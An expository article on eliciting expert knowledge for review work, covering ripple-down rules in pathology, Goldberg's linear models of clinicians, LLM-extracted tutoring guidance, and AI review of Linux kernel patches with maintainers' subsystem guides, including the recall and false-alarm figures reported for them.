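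Members of the PEIRS group and others founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, now called Beamtree, to sell the method to laboratories. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, includes a sample report that shows how specific the comments can be. A patient taking 20 mg of the cholesterol drug Zocor had a cholesterol level of 6.5 in December and 7.3 in February, both above the upper limit of 5.5. The comment suggests a higher dose and another test in four weeks. It also advises checking TSH, because an underactive thyroid can weaken the drug's effect.

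Pathologists write these rules themselves after a few days' training. At one large private practice, they added 16,558 rules in 353 hours while the programs interpreted 6.3 million cases, an average of 77 seconds per rule and one rule for about every 380 cases. Another knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* explains that the work is quick because pathologists have already noticed what is wrong when they decide to add a rule. The 77 seconds therefore exclude the time spent reading reports and finding mistakes.

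### How accurate the rules were

Reliable figures on accuracy are harder to find than figures on speed. In the best test, researchers built ripple-down rules by hand from 8,000 cases in the thyroid data and tried them on another 1,514. The rules were wrong 2.8% of the time. ID3, a standard machine-learning program, learned its own rules from the same cases and was wrong 2.71% of the time, a difference of about one patient. Induct, a program that Gaines designed to learn ripple-down rules automatically, was wrong 2.31% of the time.

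A laboratory with thousands of correctly labelled cases might therefore do just as well without asking its experts for rules. But somebody has to label those cases, and Richards points out that with ripple-down rules experts do so during their normal work. Learned rules may also work less well on cases unlike the ones they were learned from. When IBM researchers compared several ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses, the methods performed similarly on addresses from the region that supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like.

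The figures from routine use are harder to interpret. The UNSW slides give an error rate of 0.2% for the large private practice but put a question mark after the word "error". If the figure counts only the comments that pathologists corrected, it leaves out any wrong comments they missed. Beamtree's *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023) reports that 12 laboratories released 85.4% of 7.5 million reports without a manual check in 2011. That shows how far the laboratories trusted the program, but not how often it was right. Neither figure comes from a blind comparison with specialists, such as the MYCIN trial.

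The thyroid data also show how quickly diagnostic rules can go out of date. Gaines and Compton divided 43,472 cases from 1979 to 1990 into eight consecutive groups and used Induct to learn rules from each. Rules from the first group were wrong on 4.3% of cases in the second group and on 12–14% of cases in the last four. The biggest disruption came in 1984, when the hospital changed its procedures as development of the expert system began. This presumably changed the laboratory's evidence of thyroid disease rather than the disease itself. Rules based on a single round of interviews in 1980 would have gone out of date in the same way, whereas a pathologist who corrects mistakes as they appear can keep up with such changes.

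### Repeated rules

Suppose a patient is ill and also takes thyroid hormone. In the example, rule 2 applies to her, so the program never reaches rule 3 and outputs nothing about her dose. The expert has to add the thyroid hormone condition again, as an exception to rule 2. The same knowledge is now in two places, and if it changes, somebody has to correct it in both.

The problem gets worse when a report needs several independent comments. If there are ten possible comments on the thyroid and ten on cholesterol, a program that can give only one conclusion may need 100 combined comments to cover every pairing. *Paul Compton's home page* says this restriction limited PEIRS.

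Later versions can reach several conclusions about a patient, so ten thyroid comments and ten cholesterol comments remain twenty separate items. However, a new rule might apply to many more of the stored cases. The program shows the expert one of these cases at a time, and the expert adds conditions until the rule excludes every case it should not cover. Preston and colleagues found that experts usually produced a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases. The same mistake can still come from several rules at once. Richards says that in commercial versions the expert corrects it once and the program adds the other exceptions automatically.

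The experts' rules still contain some repetition, though counting rules exaggerates it. For the full set of 9,514 thyroid cases, the experts used 550 rules and Induct needed 174. But the experts' rules averaged only 1.3 conditions each, so their set contained 731 conditions in total, compared with 478 in Induct's. The experts seem to have named the smallest difference that would separate two patients, as one would expect from people justifying a decision about a particular case.

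### Mistakes nobody notices

A program that learns from corrections depends on somebody noticing its mistakes. Richards argued in 2009 that family doctors benefited from having both a person and a machine check each report, since the machine does not get bored or tired. But when laboratories release most reports automatically, no person checks those reports. Even the 14.6% that were not released automatically in Beamtree's figures came to about 1.1 million reports in six months, or roughly 500 a day for each laboratory, which is too many for anyone to give much thought to each one.

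Part of the answer is to choose carefully which reports people see. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020), a guide to the company's software, requires an expert to approve the first report of each kind. The expert then decides how much of the rest to automate. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that the program itself should request help when a case lies beyond its competence. In one design that Richards describes, the program records the range of values that have occurred with each comment and warns the pathologist when a new patient's values fall outside that range. Another design tracks how often pathologists have accepted each rule's conclusions.

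Warnings of this kind flag unusual cases, which are not always wrong. The designers had to suppress some pointless warnings, such as those about ovulation in male patients. More seriously, if a pathologist has been approving the same mistaken comment for years, the program will treat it as normal and give no warning.

### Information missing from the record

Rule 3 works only if the laboratory knows that the patient takes thyroid hormone. If the doctor left that off the request form, her record may look just like patient 25's, and no rule can tell them apart. Gaines and Compton suggest that the expert can then look for more data, give alternative diagnoses, or add a new feature to the record. They consider the last option an advantage over machine learning, which can use only the features it receives. But experts usually need help to add new kinds of data. Preston and colleagues say that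 ordinary software engineers still have to design the record and the screens for working with it. The UNSW slides warn that if the available features do not suit the experts' reasons, the experts will take much longer and write far more rules.

This is a bigger obstacle for reviewing code or business decisions than for reading blood tests. A laboratory result arrives as a short list of named values, but the reason for rejecting a code change may not be recorded in any field, such as when old data depends on a deprecated value. Language models can read such information in ordinary text, and an agent at Meta now turns experts' corrections into edits to text files instead of formal rules.

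Pharmacists already use a ripple-down rules program from the Australian company Medscope to review patients' medicines for problems. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* says that the program finds more potential problems than pharmacists do. This suggests good recall but doesn't measure precision.

Ripple-down rules can also correct another program's mistakes. The program's answer stands unless an expert has written a rule that overrides it for that kind of case, so the expert has to write rules only for the cases the program gets wrong. Compton describes this arrangement for detecting duplicate invoices, and a 2023 study applied it to credit risk. The program can be of any type, including a machine-learning model whose training data contained too few examples of some kinds of borrower.

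## Inferring expertise from past decisions: clinicians and tutors

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) that a simple formula that copies an expert's decisions can slightly outperform the expert. He built his formulas only from clinicians' past judgments, without interviewing anyone or asking for corrections.

The judgments came from a study by another psychologist, Paul Meehl. He had gathered test results for 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics, all with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis (loss of contact with reality) or neurosis (an older term for conditions such as chronic anxiety). The test was the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire scored on multiple scales. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists use each patient's profile of scores to rate them on an 11-point scale from least to most psychotic.

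For each clinician, Goldberg calculated 11 weights, one for each scale on the test, so that the weighted sum of a patient's scores came as close as possible to that clinician's rating. He used the true diagnoses only after calculating the weights, to see whether the clinician or the formula had done better. The table gives the correlation of each set of ratings with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

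| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Best possible formula, using the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Most accurate copy of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Copy of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical copy of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate copy | 0.16 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

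The typical gain was small, but 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinician they came from. To check that the weights would hold for other patients, Goldberg recalculated them from part of the data and compared clinician and formula on the rest. The formula was more accurate in 86% of the comparisons when the weights came from half the patients, and in 72% when they came from only a tenth.

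Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. The clinicians would probably have expected the formulas to do badly, because they believed that a profile had to be read as a pattern, and a weighted sum ignores patterns.

Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings raised accuracy more than modeling a typical clinician did, but it takes a lot of work because every clinician has to judge every patient. A model of the average ratings kept most of the gain without requiring clinicians to rate any more patients.

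Copying an expert is second-best to learning from actual outcomes. According to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1954 book by Meehl reviewed studies in which formulas based on actual outcomes predicted better than clinicians. Goldberg agreed that anyone who knows how past cases turned out should use that information. He meant his method for people who don't know, and many organisations that review work are in that position because they record each verdict but often not whether it was right. A copy can keep the expert's misconceptions along with the expert's skill, and averaging several experts doesn't remove a misconception they share.

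### When a copy beats the expert

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, shows when a copy will do better than the original. It treats an expert as someone who can't observe the truth directly and has to judge it from cues, such as test scores. Its equation involves two formulas that weight the same cues and add them up. One predicts the truth, and the other predicts the expert's judgments:

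r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)

- **r** is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the truth.
- **Rₑ** is the correlation between the first formula's predictions and the truth. It is high when the cues are informative.
- **Rₛ** is the correlation between the second formula's predictions and the expert's judgments. It is high when the expert applies the same weights every time.
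- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the expert gives each cue about the weight it deserves.
- **C** is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive when the expert tends to depart from the second formula in the right direction.

A copy applies the expert's weights with perfect consistency, so Rₛ becomes 1. The second half of the equation disappears because √(1−1) is 0, leaving G·Rₑ as the copy's accuracy.

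Suppose G is 0.95, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.8. If C is 0, the expert's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.456, and the copy's is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. If C is 0.3, the second half of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.144 to the expert's accuracy, raising it to 0.60, which is higher than the copy's 0.57. The two accuracies are equal when C is about 0.24.

The copy therefore removes the expert's inconsistency but also loses any valid knowledge that the formula cannot express. Suppose a formula predicts an engineer's verdicts on code changes from the size of the change, the author's experience and whether the automatic tests pass. An experienced colleague submits a small change that passes every test but deletes a deprecated value that stored data depends on. The formula would approve the change, but the engineer correctly rejects it because she knows about the stored data, and this knowledge raises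 C.

If she rejected a harmless change because she was tired, she would also be departing from the formula. Both departures lower Rₛ, and they look the same in the record of verdicts. Someone has to find out which rejections were right before deciding whether the formula has removed noise or discarded expertise.

In Goldberg's data, the typical clinician had a G of 0.68, an Rₑ of 0.46, an Rₛ of 0.77 and a C of 0.08. Perfect consistency raised the copy's accuracy by about 0.07 and the lost knowledge lowered it by about 0.05, so the copy was only slightly more accurate than the clinician. The average of all 29 clinicians' judgments already had an Rₛ of 0.89, because individual lapses had mostly cancelled out. Perfect consistency then added only 0.04, less than the lost knowledge took away, so the copy of the average was slightly less accurate than the average itself.

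### Later evidence on experts

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks. People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the copies' was 0.64. This probably overstates how well the copies would replace experts. About three-quarters of the laboratory tasks had only two or three cues, which left little room for knowledge that a weighted sum would miss. The copies' accuracy was also calculated from the equation, not measured on new cases.

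Copying leaves out more of experts' skill than novices'. The average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. With a C of 0.17, the expert in the worked example would score 0.54, still slightly below the copy's 0.57. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that copies had less of an advantage when people had to work out the cues instead of being given them. This matters for review because much of a reviewer's skill may lie in knowing where to look.

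Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analysed 52 tasks, leaving out studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy. Copies were more accurate in 42 of them, with an average lead of 0.07. The lead over experts was only 0.03, with a margin of error that includes zero, while the lead over novices was 0.12. A second analysis, which corrected for measurement error, raised the overall lead to 0.23 and put experts slightly ahead of novices in how much they gained. The data therefore don't settle who benefits more from copying. Several of the tasks resemble review:

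| Judges | Task | Copy's lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 loan officers | Judge whether large firms could repay a loan | 0.09 |
| 1 graduate admissions committee | Decide on applicants | 0.06 |
| 43 bank loan officers | Predict which corporations would go bankrupt | 0.03 |
| 3 pathologists | Judge the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides | −0.01 |
| 40 general practitioners | Decide whether to prescribe an antidepressant | −0.05 |
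| 6 polygraph examiners | Judge whether a person was lying about a theft | −0.06 |
| 16 insurance managers | Predict which salesmen would succeed | −0.08 |

A model that copies a loan officer's decisions can take figures straight from a firm's accounts. But the formula for the pathologists used nine cues, which someone has to supply by looking at the slide. Part of the expertise therefore goes into describing the case, as it did with MYCIN, which relied on a person to say that an organism was rod-shaped.

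### A language model reads the teachers' replies

Much of what experts leave behind is text, such as the code-review comments that some software teams now mine for guidance. A language model can read this text without anyone turning it into numbers first, and can write out what it finds so that people can check it and other programs can use it.

The best test of this so far concerns mathematics tutoring and builds on *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023). They collected 700 online exchanges in which a primary-school child made a mistake and a novice tutor replied, and had experienced teachers write better replies. In one exchange, the child was asked how many cookies Mike has left if he starts with four and eats three, and answered ten. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point. The teacher suggested drawing four cookies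 and erasing the three that Mike ate.

Wang and colleagues also spent several months learning how four teachers made these decisions. Two of the teachers rewrote tutors' replies and met a researcher every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. This produced a three-step procedure, which the other two teachers checked. The teacher infers the type of error, chooses a strategy, and identifies the intention behind it, using a menu of options for each step. For example, a teacher might decide that the child had guessed, that the tutor should simplify the question, and that the purpose was to help the child understand the method.

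Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried to get the same knowledge without interviews. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and gave it 320 of the exchanges, as many as it could take in at once. Each exchange included the novice's reply and the teacher's. The researchers asked the model to extract the decisions that expert teachers make before replying.

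The version they later showed to novices had eight steps: identifying the mistake, acknowledging the child's effort, explaining the concept, asking probing questions, giving an example, encouraging another attempt, checking that the child had understood, and finishing with praise.

Cho and colleagues compared this guidance with four alternatives:

- steps from the same exchanges, with the model limited to exactly three;
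- steps that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any exchanges;
- the three steps from the interviews, with their menus;
- no guidance.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o replied to 122 mistakes from exchanges it had not seen, using each kind of guidance in turn. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the overall score was the average of the three. The researchers repeated the whole process ten times.

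In the second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each replied to five mistakes. Beforehand, they saw three worked examples, either alone or with one of the sets of steps. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers subtracted each score from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
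|---|---|---|
| Steps from 320 exchanges, free format | 0.716 | −0.088 |
| Steps from 320 exchanges, exactly three | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Steps from interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Steps written without exchanges | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| None | 0 | 0.843 |

The free-format steps from the exchanges beat the interview steps by 0.246 points in the first experiment. In the second, they left novices 0.517 points closer to the experts. The novices using them scored slightly higher than the experts, but the margin of error is wide enough that their true performance could be well below the experts'.

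Asking for exactly three steps, to match the interview version, lowered the score of GPT-4o's replies by 0.093 points. Among novices, it eliminated the advantage over the interview steps. This probably happened because the three-step version had no step about encouraging the child. Other fixed templates may lose knowledge in the same way, because the model has to leave out whatever doesn't fit.

In both experiments, steps that GPT-4o wrote from its general training, without seeing any exchanges, did about as well as the teachers' steps, which came from months of interviews.

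### How much the scores show

Most of the advantage over the interview steps was in tone. In GPT-4o's replies, the score for caring rose by 0.448, about 60% of the overall gain. The score for sounding human rose by 0.119 and the score for usefulness by 0.170, though the gain in usefulness could be due to chance. Among novices, the only clear difference was in caring. In the free-format steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort, and around 60% of the replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

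Cho and colleagues read their results as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. But "praise the effort first" isn't hard to put into words, and the interview steps include encouragement only as one of about ten options in two of the menus. It seems more likely that nobody thought to give it its own step, which would make it a case of Collins's mismatched saliences.

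The comparison also put the interview steps at a disadvantage. In Wang and colleagues' own test, a teacher or the model itself chose from the menus for each exchange before the model replied. In the new experiments, GPT-4o and the novices received the whole menus as bare lists of options, while the steps from the exchanges were full sentences telling the tutor what to do. Part of the 0.246 may therefore come from clearer instructions. A fairer comparison would have rewritten the interview steps as full sentences of instruction too.

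The scoring raises a bigger doubt. GPT-4o rated the experienced teachers' own replies only 0.041 points higher than its own unguided ones, but human judges had found a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues had other teachers compare replies with the novice tutor's original on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing who had written them. The experts' replies averaged 1.02, while those from unguided GPT-4, an earlier model, averaged 0.51. The best result for any model was 0.84.

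The two studies used different models, and Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness to penalise replies that give the answer away. Even so, a scorer that rates experienced teachers barely above an unguided model may not capture much of what makes them experts.

Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scoring against eight experienced tutors, who rated 40 replies in total. The tutors' rankings had a correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's. The correlation was 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness and 0.53 for sounding human. The tutors agreed well with each other about usefulness, so the lower correlation there probably reflects a fault in GPT-4o's scoring. Usefulness is arguably the most important quality in a tutor's reply. Forty replies are also too few to confirm a difference as small as 0.246.

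The pattern was the same when another company's model replaced GPT-4o as the scorer. The researchers also repeated the first experiment using two Claude models from late 2025 throughout, and steps from the exchanges again did better than those from the interviews. But the three sets of model-written steps did not differ significantly, so reading the exchanges gave these models no measurable benefit. This is possibly because the Claude models' training data extends into 2025 and may include Wang and colleagues' paper, which appeared in October 2023, just after GPT-4o's training data ends. With a weaker model from early 2024, the interview steps came out ahead.

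The best evidence that the steps contain knowledge specific to teaching mathematics is a comparison with general tips on correcting students, published by two American universities. The tips and the steps from the exchanges produced about the same overall score. But the steps produced usefulness scores that were 0.404 and 0.603 points higher, while the tips produced equal or higher scores for caring.

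This method also requires enough examples. When GPT-4o wrote its steps from only one to three exchanges, the replies scored near or below the experts' own, and lower than when it wrote the steps from no exchanges. Presumably it treated the peculiarities of a few cases as general rules. With many more exchanges, the scores rose and then levelled off.

### What a test of review would need

Tutors in these experiments always knew that the child had made a mistake and only had to decide what to say about it, whereas a reviewer has to find out whether there is a mistake. The scores therefore don't measure recall or precision. Most of the gain came from kindness, which does little to help a reviewer find faults.

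A comparable test could use a software team's archive of reviewed changes. A language model would read the older changes, with the experts' comments and verdicts, and write out what the experts look for. Researchers would interview the same experts and write up their answers in the same style and at a similar length. One AI reviewer would then examine the same later changes under six conditions: with the archive guidance, the interview guidance, both, a general checklist, guidance it had written without either source, and no guidance. Adding a simple formula in Goldberg's style to the comparison would show whether the language model performed well enough to justify the extra effort.

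The hardest part would be establishing which changes were faulty. Goldberg could show that copies beat clinicians only because he had diagnoses that did not come from those clinicians. If the test used one expert's verdicts as the truth, no reviewer could score higher than that expert. The test would count an error whenever the AI correctly approved a change that the expert had mistakenly rejected.

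The team could check whether accepted changes led to failures later. Rejected changes never went into use, so at least two experts who had not seen the original verdict would have to judge them. The same experts should also judge a sample of the accepted changes, because some faults take years to cause a failure.

The archive would need to be large. Suppose the reviewer finds half the faults with one kind of guidance and 60% with another. If each kind were tested on different changes, telling them apart reliably would take nearly 400 known faults for each, or almost 4,000 changes for each if one in ten is faulty. Testing every kind on the same changes would reduce that number.

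The test should also report results separately for faults that only an insider would recognise, such as deleting the deprecated value. A model that condenses hundreds of reviews into eight general steps will probably leave out a warning that came up once. An interviewer could also miss it if no question reminded the engineer of it.

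## Reviewing Linux kernel patches with maintainers' written knowledge

Some Linux kernel developers now write such warnings in text files, roughly one for each area of the code, and an AI reviewer reads the relevant files before it examines a change. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and divides memory and processor time among programs, so a mistake in it can crash the whole machine or give an attacker control of it.

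A patch is a proposed change to the kernel. Its author emails it to a public mailing list, where other developers review it, as Mintlify describes in a guide for new contributors. Most lists belong to a subsystem, a part of the kernel such as memory management or networking. Each subsystem has maintainers who decide which patches to accept.

Maintainers have written down some of their requirements. The Linux kernel documentation's *Review checklist for kvm patches* covers KVM, the subsystem that runs virtual machines. It includes requirements that new features be off by default and that authors document any new interface for ordinary programs. But reviewers also need to know the code's invariants, which are conditions that must always be true for the code to work. For example, a function might rely on its caller already holding a lock that stops two processors from changing the same data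 at once. A patch that breaks this invariant may pass every test, because the damage appears only when two processors reach the same line at nearly the same moment.

In December 2025, the computer scientist Julia Lawall wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that invariants exist in the developer's head and, for a limited time, in the head of anyone who has tried to reconstruct them. In *Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility*, Tso (2025) replied that AI review prompts by fellow kernel developer Chris Mason recorded some invariants that the kernel's documentation did not cover.

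### Mason's review prompts

Mason originally wrote the prompts for Claude, Anthropic's language model. Some of the files explain how to review a patch, and the main one contains a checklist and lists the other files the model should load. Others are subsystem guides, which describe how each part of the kernel works. For a patch to the scheduler, which decides what runs next on each processor, the model loads the scheduler guide and can skip the network storage guide.

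*Kernel patch review prompts*, an early description from kernel-patches, explains that the guides were needed because many of the false positives came from Claude not understanding the kernel. Mason found Claude good at following the logic of code and at spotting memory used after it is freed. It was only fair at tracking how many parts of the kernel are still using an object, which developers do in many different ways, and "really bad" at race conditions, which are bugs that depend on timing. He also noticed that bug reports with longer explanations were more likely to be false alarms.

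Maintainers contributed the guides to the scheduler and to NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. Mason says that others reviewed the details on storage devices and on BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. For BPF, Mason also read developers' replies to the AI's reviews and adjusted the prompts by hand. This is elicitation by correction, as in the pathology laboratories, except that the experts did not write the rules themselves. An AI drafted most of the other guides, and this later caused an argument.

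In *AI review prompt updates* (January 2026), Mason divided the review into separate tasks. The model now examines a large patch in chunks and can search past email discussions for relevant comments. Mason also added a task for patches that respond to reports from syzkaller, a program that finds kernel bugs automatically. He did this because his prompts had the model look for bugs in a patch but not check whether the author had correctly understood the problem. He reported that the new version caught more bugs, but gave no figures and asked other developers to compare it with the old one.

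### A guide to hypervisor code

Fuad Tabba, an engineer at Google, wrote the guides to KVM and to 64-bit Arm processors. He looked for cases that would be easy to miss or that a language model would get wrong. While doing this he found real bugs, which he set out to fix in a series of eight KVM patches (Tabba, 2026).

WARN_ON, a command that programmers insert to check for something that should never happen, is easy to misuse in this code. In most of the kernel, it records a warning and the machine keeps running. But part of KVM runs at a more privileged level of the processor, called EL2, where WARN_ON can bring down the whole machine. Scull (2021), in a patch to the EL2 code, explains how a related command, BUG_ON, works there. The processor raises an exception, and the EL2 code responds by calling its panic routine.

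Suppose a patch adds a WARN_ON to the EL2 code to report a failed memory allocation. A language model trained on thousands of harmless WARN_ONs from elsewhere in the kernel may well let this one through. If a guide explains that a WARN_ON at EL2 can crash the whole machine, the model has a reason to check whether a virtual machine could cause the failure on purpose. If it could, one customer of a cloud company could crash a computer that other customers share.

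Tabba ran an AI review on his own computer with the updated guides, and it flagged all the bugs he had found. He used some of its feedback in his patch descriptions, including a point about the effect of WARN_ON at EL2.

### Sashiko's eleven stages

Mason's prompts were also the starting point for Sashiko, an agent that Roman Gushchin announced on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko* (2026). He and his colleagues at Google named it after a Japanese style of stitching that reinforces worn cloth. At launch, Sashiko used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model to review every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others.

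The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, the project's own description, lists eleven stages:

1. Work out what the patch is for, and look for design flaws and for changes that would break existing programs.
2. Compare the code with the author's description, looking for missing pieces and unmentioned side effects.
3. Trace the order in which the code runs, looking for faulty logic, ignored errors and counts that are off by one.
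4. Check that the code releases memory and other resources exactly once, and never uses them afterwards.
5. Check the locks, including for deadlocks, in which two parts of the kernel wait for each other forever.
6. Look for security holes, such as writing past the end of a buffer.
7. Review any code that controls hardware as a hardware engineer would.
8. Merge duplicate concerns.
9. Compare the remaining concerns with those that earlier stages dismissed, and keep only the ones that survive a check against the code.
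10. Verify what is left, remove false positives and estimate how serious each fault is.
11. Write a polite email with comments beside the relevant lines.

The first seven stages should raise recall, since the model checks the patch for a different kind of fault in each one. The next three should raise precision.

Gushchin first tried Mason's prompts with minimal changes, but had trouble keeping Sashiko stable. He reports that the new multi-stage protocol improved the discovery rate by "almost 10%", but doesn't specify whether this means 10% more bugs or ten percentage points. If the improved rate was the 53.6% the project later published, the old rate would have been about 49% in the first case and about 44% in the second.

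He concluded that facts about a subsystem should be stored without commands or references to a particular tool, so that any reviewer can use them. Some general instructions, such as how to judge severity, can also be shared between tools, but the review protocol is hard to share because it depends on the model and software that run it. Tso and others had used Mason's prompts successfully with two versions of Gemini, which supports the point about facts. A system at Meta also stores its facts and procedures separately.

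### A bug in a debugging tool

In June 2026, Sashiko reported a fault in a KVM tool that prints a map of a virtual machine's memory. The tool scans the memory from start to finish and groups neighbouring addresses with the same permissions into a region. It prints a region when it detects a change in permissions, such as from read-only to writable.

Suppose the first gigabyte is read-only, the next two are writable, and the fourth and last is read-only. The tool prints the first region when it reaches the writable memory, and the second when it reaches the fourth gigabyte. Nothing comes after that, so the tool detects no further change and never prints the third region.

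The fix, *KVM: arm64: ptdump: Flush the last region*, calls the printing function once more at the end of the memory, with an artificial value of −1 that always counts as a change. It also stops that extra call from printing a heading for a section that doesn't exist. The author credited Sashiko with reporting the bug and traced it to an earlier, accepted change.

Human reviewers had missed the bug, but finding it takes no unwritten knowledge of KVM. Anyone who follows the loop to its end can see the problem, and Sashiko's third stage is designed to follow code in this way. Many of the bugs Sashiko catches may be of this kind, in which case it succeeds more by following code thoroughly than by using maintainers' expertise.

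### Finding bugs that people missed

When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" tag that names the earlier change responsible. Gushchin used these tags to collect 1,000 recent bugs without filtering them, and Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53.6% of them. All 1,000 had passed human review, so the Linux Foundation describes the result as "in some sense" above the human level.

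That comparison is unfair to human reviewers, because the sample contains only bugs they missed. Suppose developers submit patches with a total of 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 80. Of the 20 that get through, Sashiko would find about 11. It might find all or none of the other 80, so its overall recall could be from 11% to 91%.

The figure is more useful for deciding whether to add Sashiko to the existing reviewers, since it estimates how many of the bugs they miss the program would catch. But the sample leaves out bugs that nobody has found, which may be the hardest ones. The benefit would also shrink if people reviewed less carefully because they expected Sashiko to catch what they missed. Google donates Sashiko's computing time, and Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, hopes the community will still be able to do its own reviews if the donations stop.

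Mason's early tests used the same approach on a smaller scale. His prompts found 50% of 300 bugs that developers had fixed between two kernel releases. The difference between this result and 53.6% of 1,000 could easily be chance, and the two tests used different bugs and models, so they don't show which system was better.

### False alarms

Precision is harder to measure than recall, because someone has to check each report. Mason estimated that about half of the findings from his early prompts were false. In March 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes, a memory management maintainer, judged Sashiko's comments on one of his patch sets to be about half signal and half noise. He still called the review very useful, because it had led him to fix several bugs.

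The Linux Foundation puts Sashiko's false positive rate "well within 20% range", based on a limited number of manual checks, and says most of the false positives are in a grey area. In a later count covering about 1,500 email threads, about 85% of findings were classed as true and 10% as false, and accuracy for severe findings was nearly 97%. If findings were classed by developers' replies, the count would leave out any that nobody answered. This could bias the results in either direction, because developers may be more likely to reply to findings they agree with or to ones that annoy them.

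| Reviewer | Test | Bugs found | Findings judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason's early prompts with Claude | 300 past bugs; separate runs on new patches | 50% | About 50% |
| Sashiko with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000 past bugs; limited manual checks | 53.6% | Under 20% |
| Sashiko, March 2026 | Stoakes's impression of one set of patches | Not measured | About 50% |
| Sashiko, later count | About 1,500 email threads | Not measured | About 10% |

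These figures concern Sashiko's findings and don't show how often it raises a false alarm about a sound patch. Measuring that would require patches known to be free of bugs. Gushchin asked for a collection of such patches in March, and Stoakes replied that he wasn't sure perfect patches existed in the kernel. Gushchin agreed that this made the problem so hard.

Automated review also involves a trade-off between precision and recall. Gushchin thought Mason's prompts had at first put so much weight on avoiding false positives that they missed real bugs, though he had no firm data. One of his ideas was to send every finding to the patch's author but copy in the maintainers only for serious ones. An author who has just written the code can probably dismiss a false alarm faster than a maintainer reading the code for the first time.

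### Whether the guides help

No published test isolates the effect of the subsystem guides. Gushchin's comparison changed the review protocol, and his 53.6% is for the whole system. Tabba's run with his guides flagged every bug, but he had found those bugs while writing the guides, so the result may not carry over to other bugs. There was also no matching run without the guides, so we don't know how many of the bugs the model would have found anyway.

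Sashiko comes with a benchmarking tool, so someone could test it on the same 1,000 bugs once with the guides and once without. Suppose it found 40 bugs only with the guides and 20 only without them. Recall would be just two percentage points higher with the guides. Sashiko's output varies from run to run, so some bugs would be found in only one run even if the guides made no difference, but they would split about equally between the two runs. A split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time.

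The test should also count false alarms, since Mason introduced the guides largely to reduce them. A third run could add instructions on how to review to the guides. Gushchin suspects from experience that long documentation may be counterproductive and that a short list of high-level concepts can help a lot. Researchers have run controlled tests of guidance files for writing code, but not of the kernel guides.

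The benefit probably depends on what the model already knows. Gushchin is "pretty sure" that the large models have trained on the kernel's source code, so he wants the guides to cover only recent developments and what he calls tribal knowledge, such as the outcome of a hallway conversation at a conference. Collins and Thorne made a similar point about physicists' private conversations.

However, kernel developers discuss much of their work, including patches, on public mailing lists. A model can search the archives using Mason's prompts, and anyone can read the code. Most companies keep their discussions and code private, so a model may have seen neither before it reviews a company's work. A company guide would have to explain things that a kernel guide can leave out, but it might also improve reviews more.

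### The argument over AI-drafted guides

In a January 2026 discussion about whether to move Mason's prompts into the kernel's documentation, Stoakes warned that invariants with subtle errors would be worse than no documentation. He saw the AI as an expert's assistant and suggested that a maintainer with the right expertise formally approve anything it produced. Mason agreed and wanted each subsystem to own its guide. If a subsystem wasn't interested, he would include only obviously correct details or not run reviews on its patches at all.

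The subject came up again in April, when Tso raised the copyright problems of pasting AI-written text into the documentation. Stoakes replied that he didn't think anyone was proposing this. He strongly opposed it and had recently rejected some AI-written documentation for memory management. Mason then pointed out that the subsystem guides were mostly AI-generated, and linked to one on memory management. He expected reviewers to find bugs and inaccuracies in the guides, but thought they were not so wrong as to be useless.

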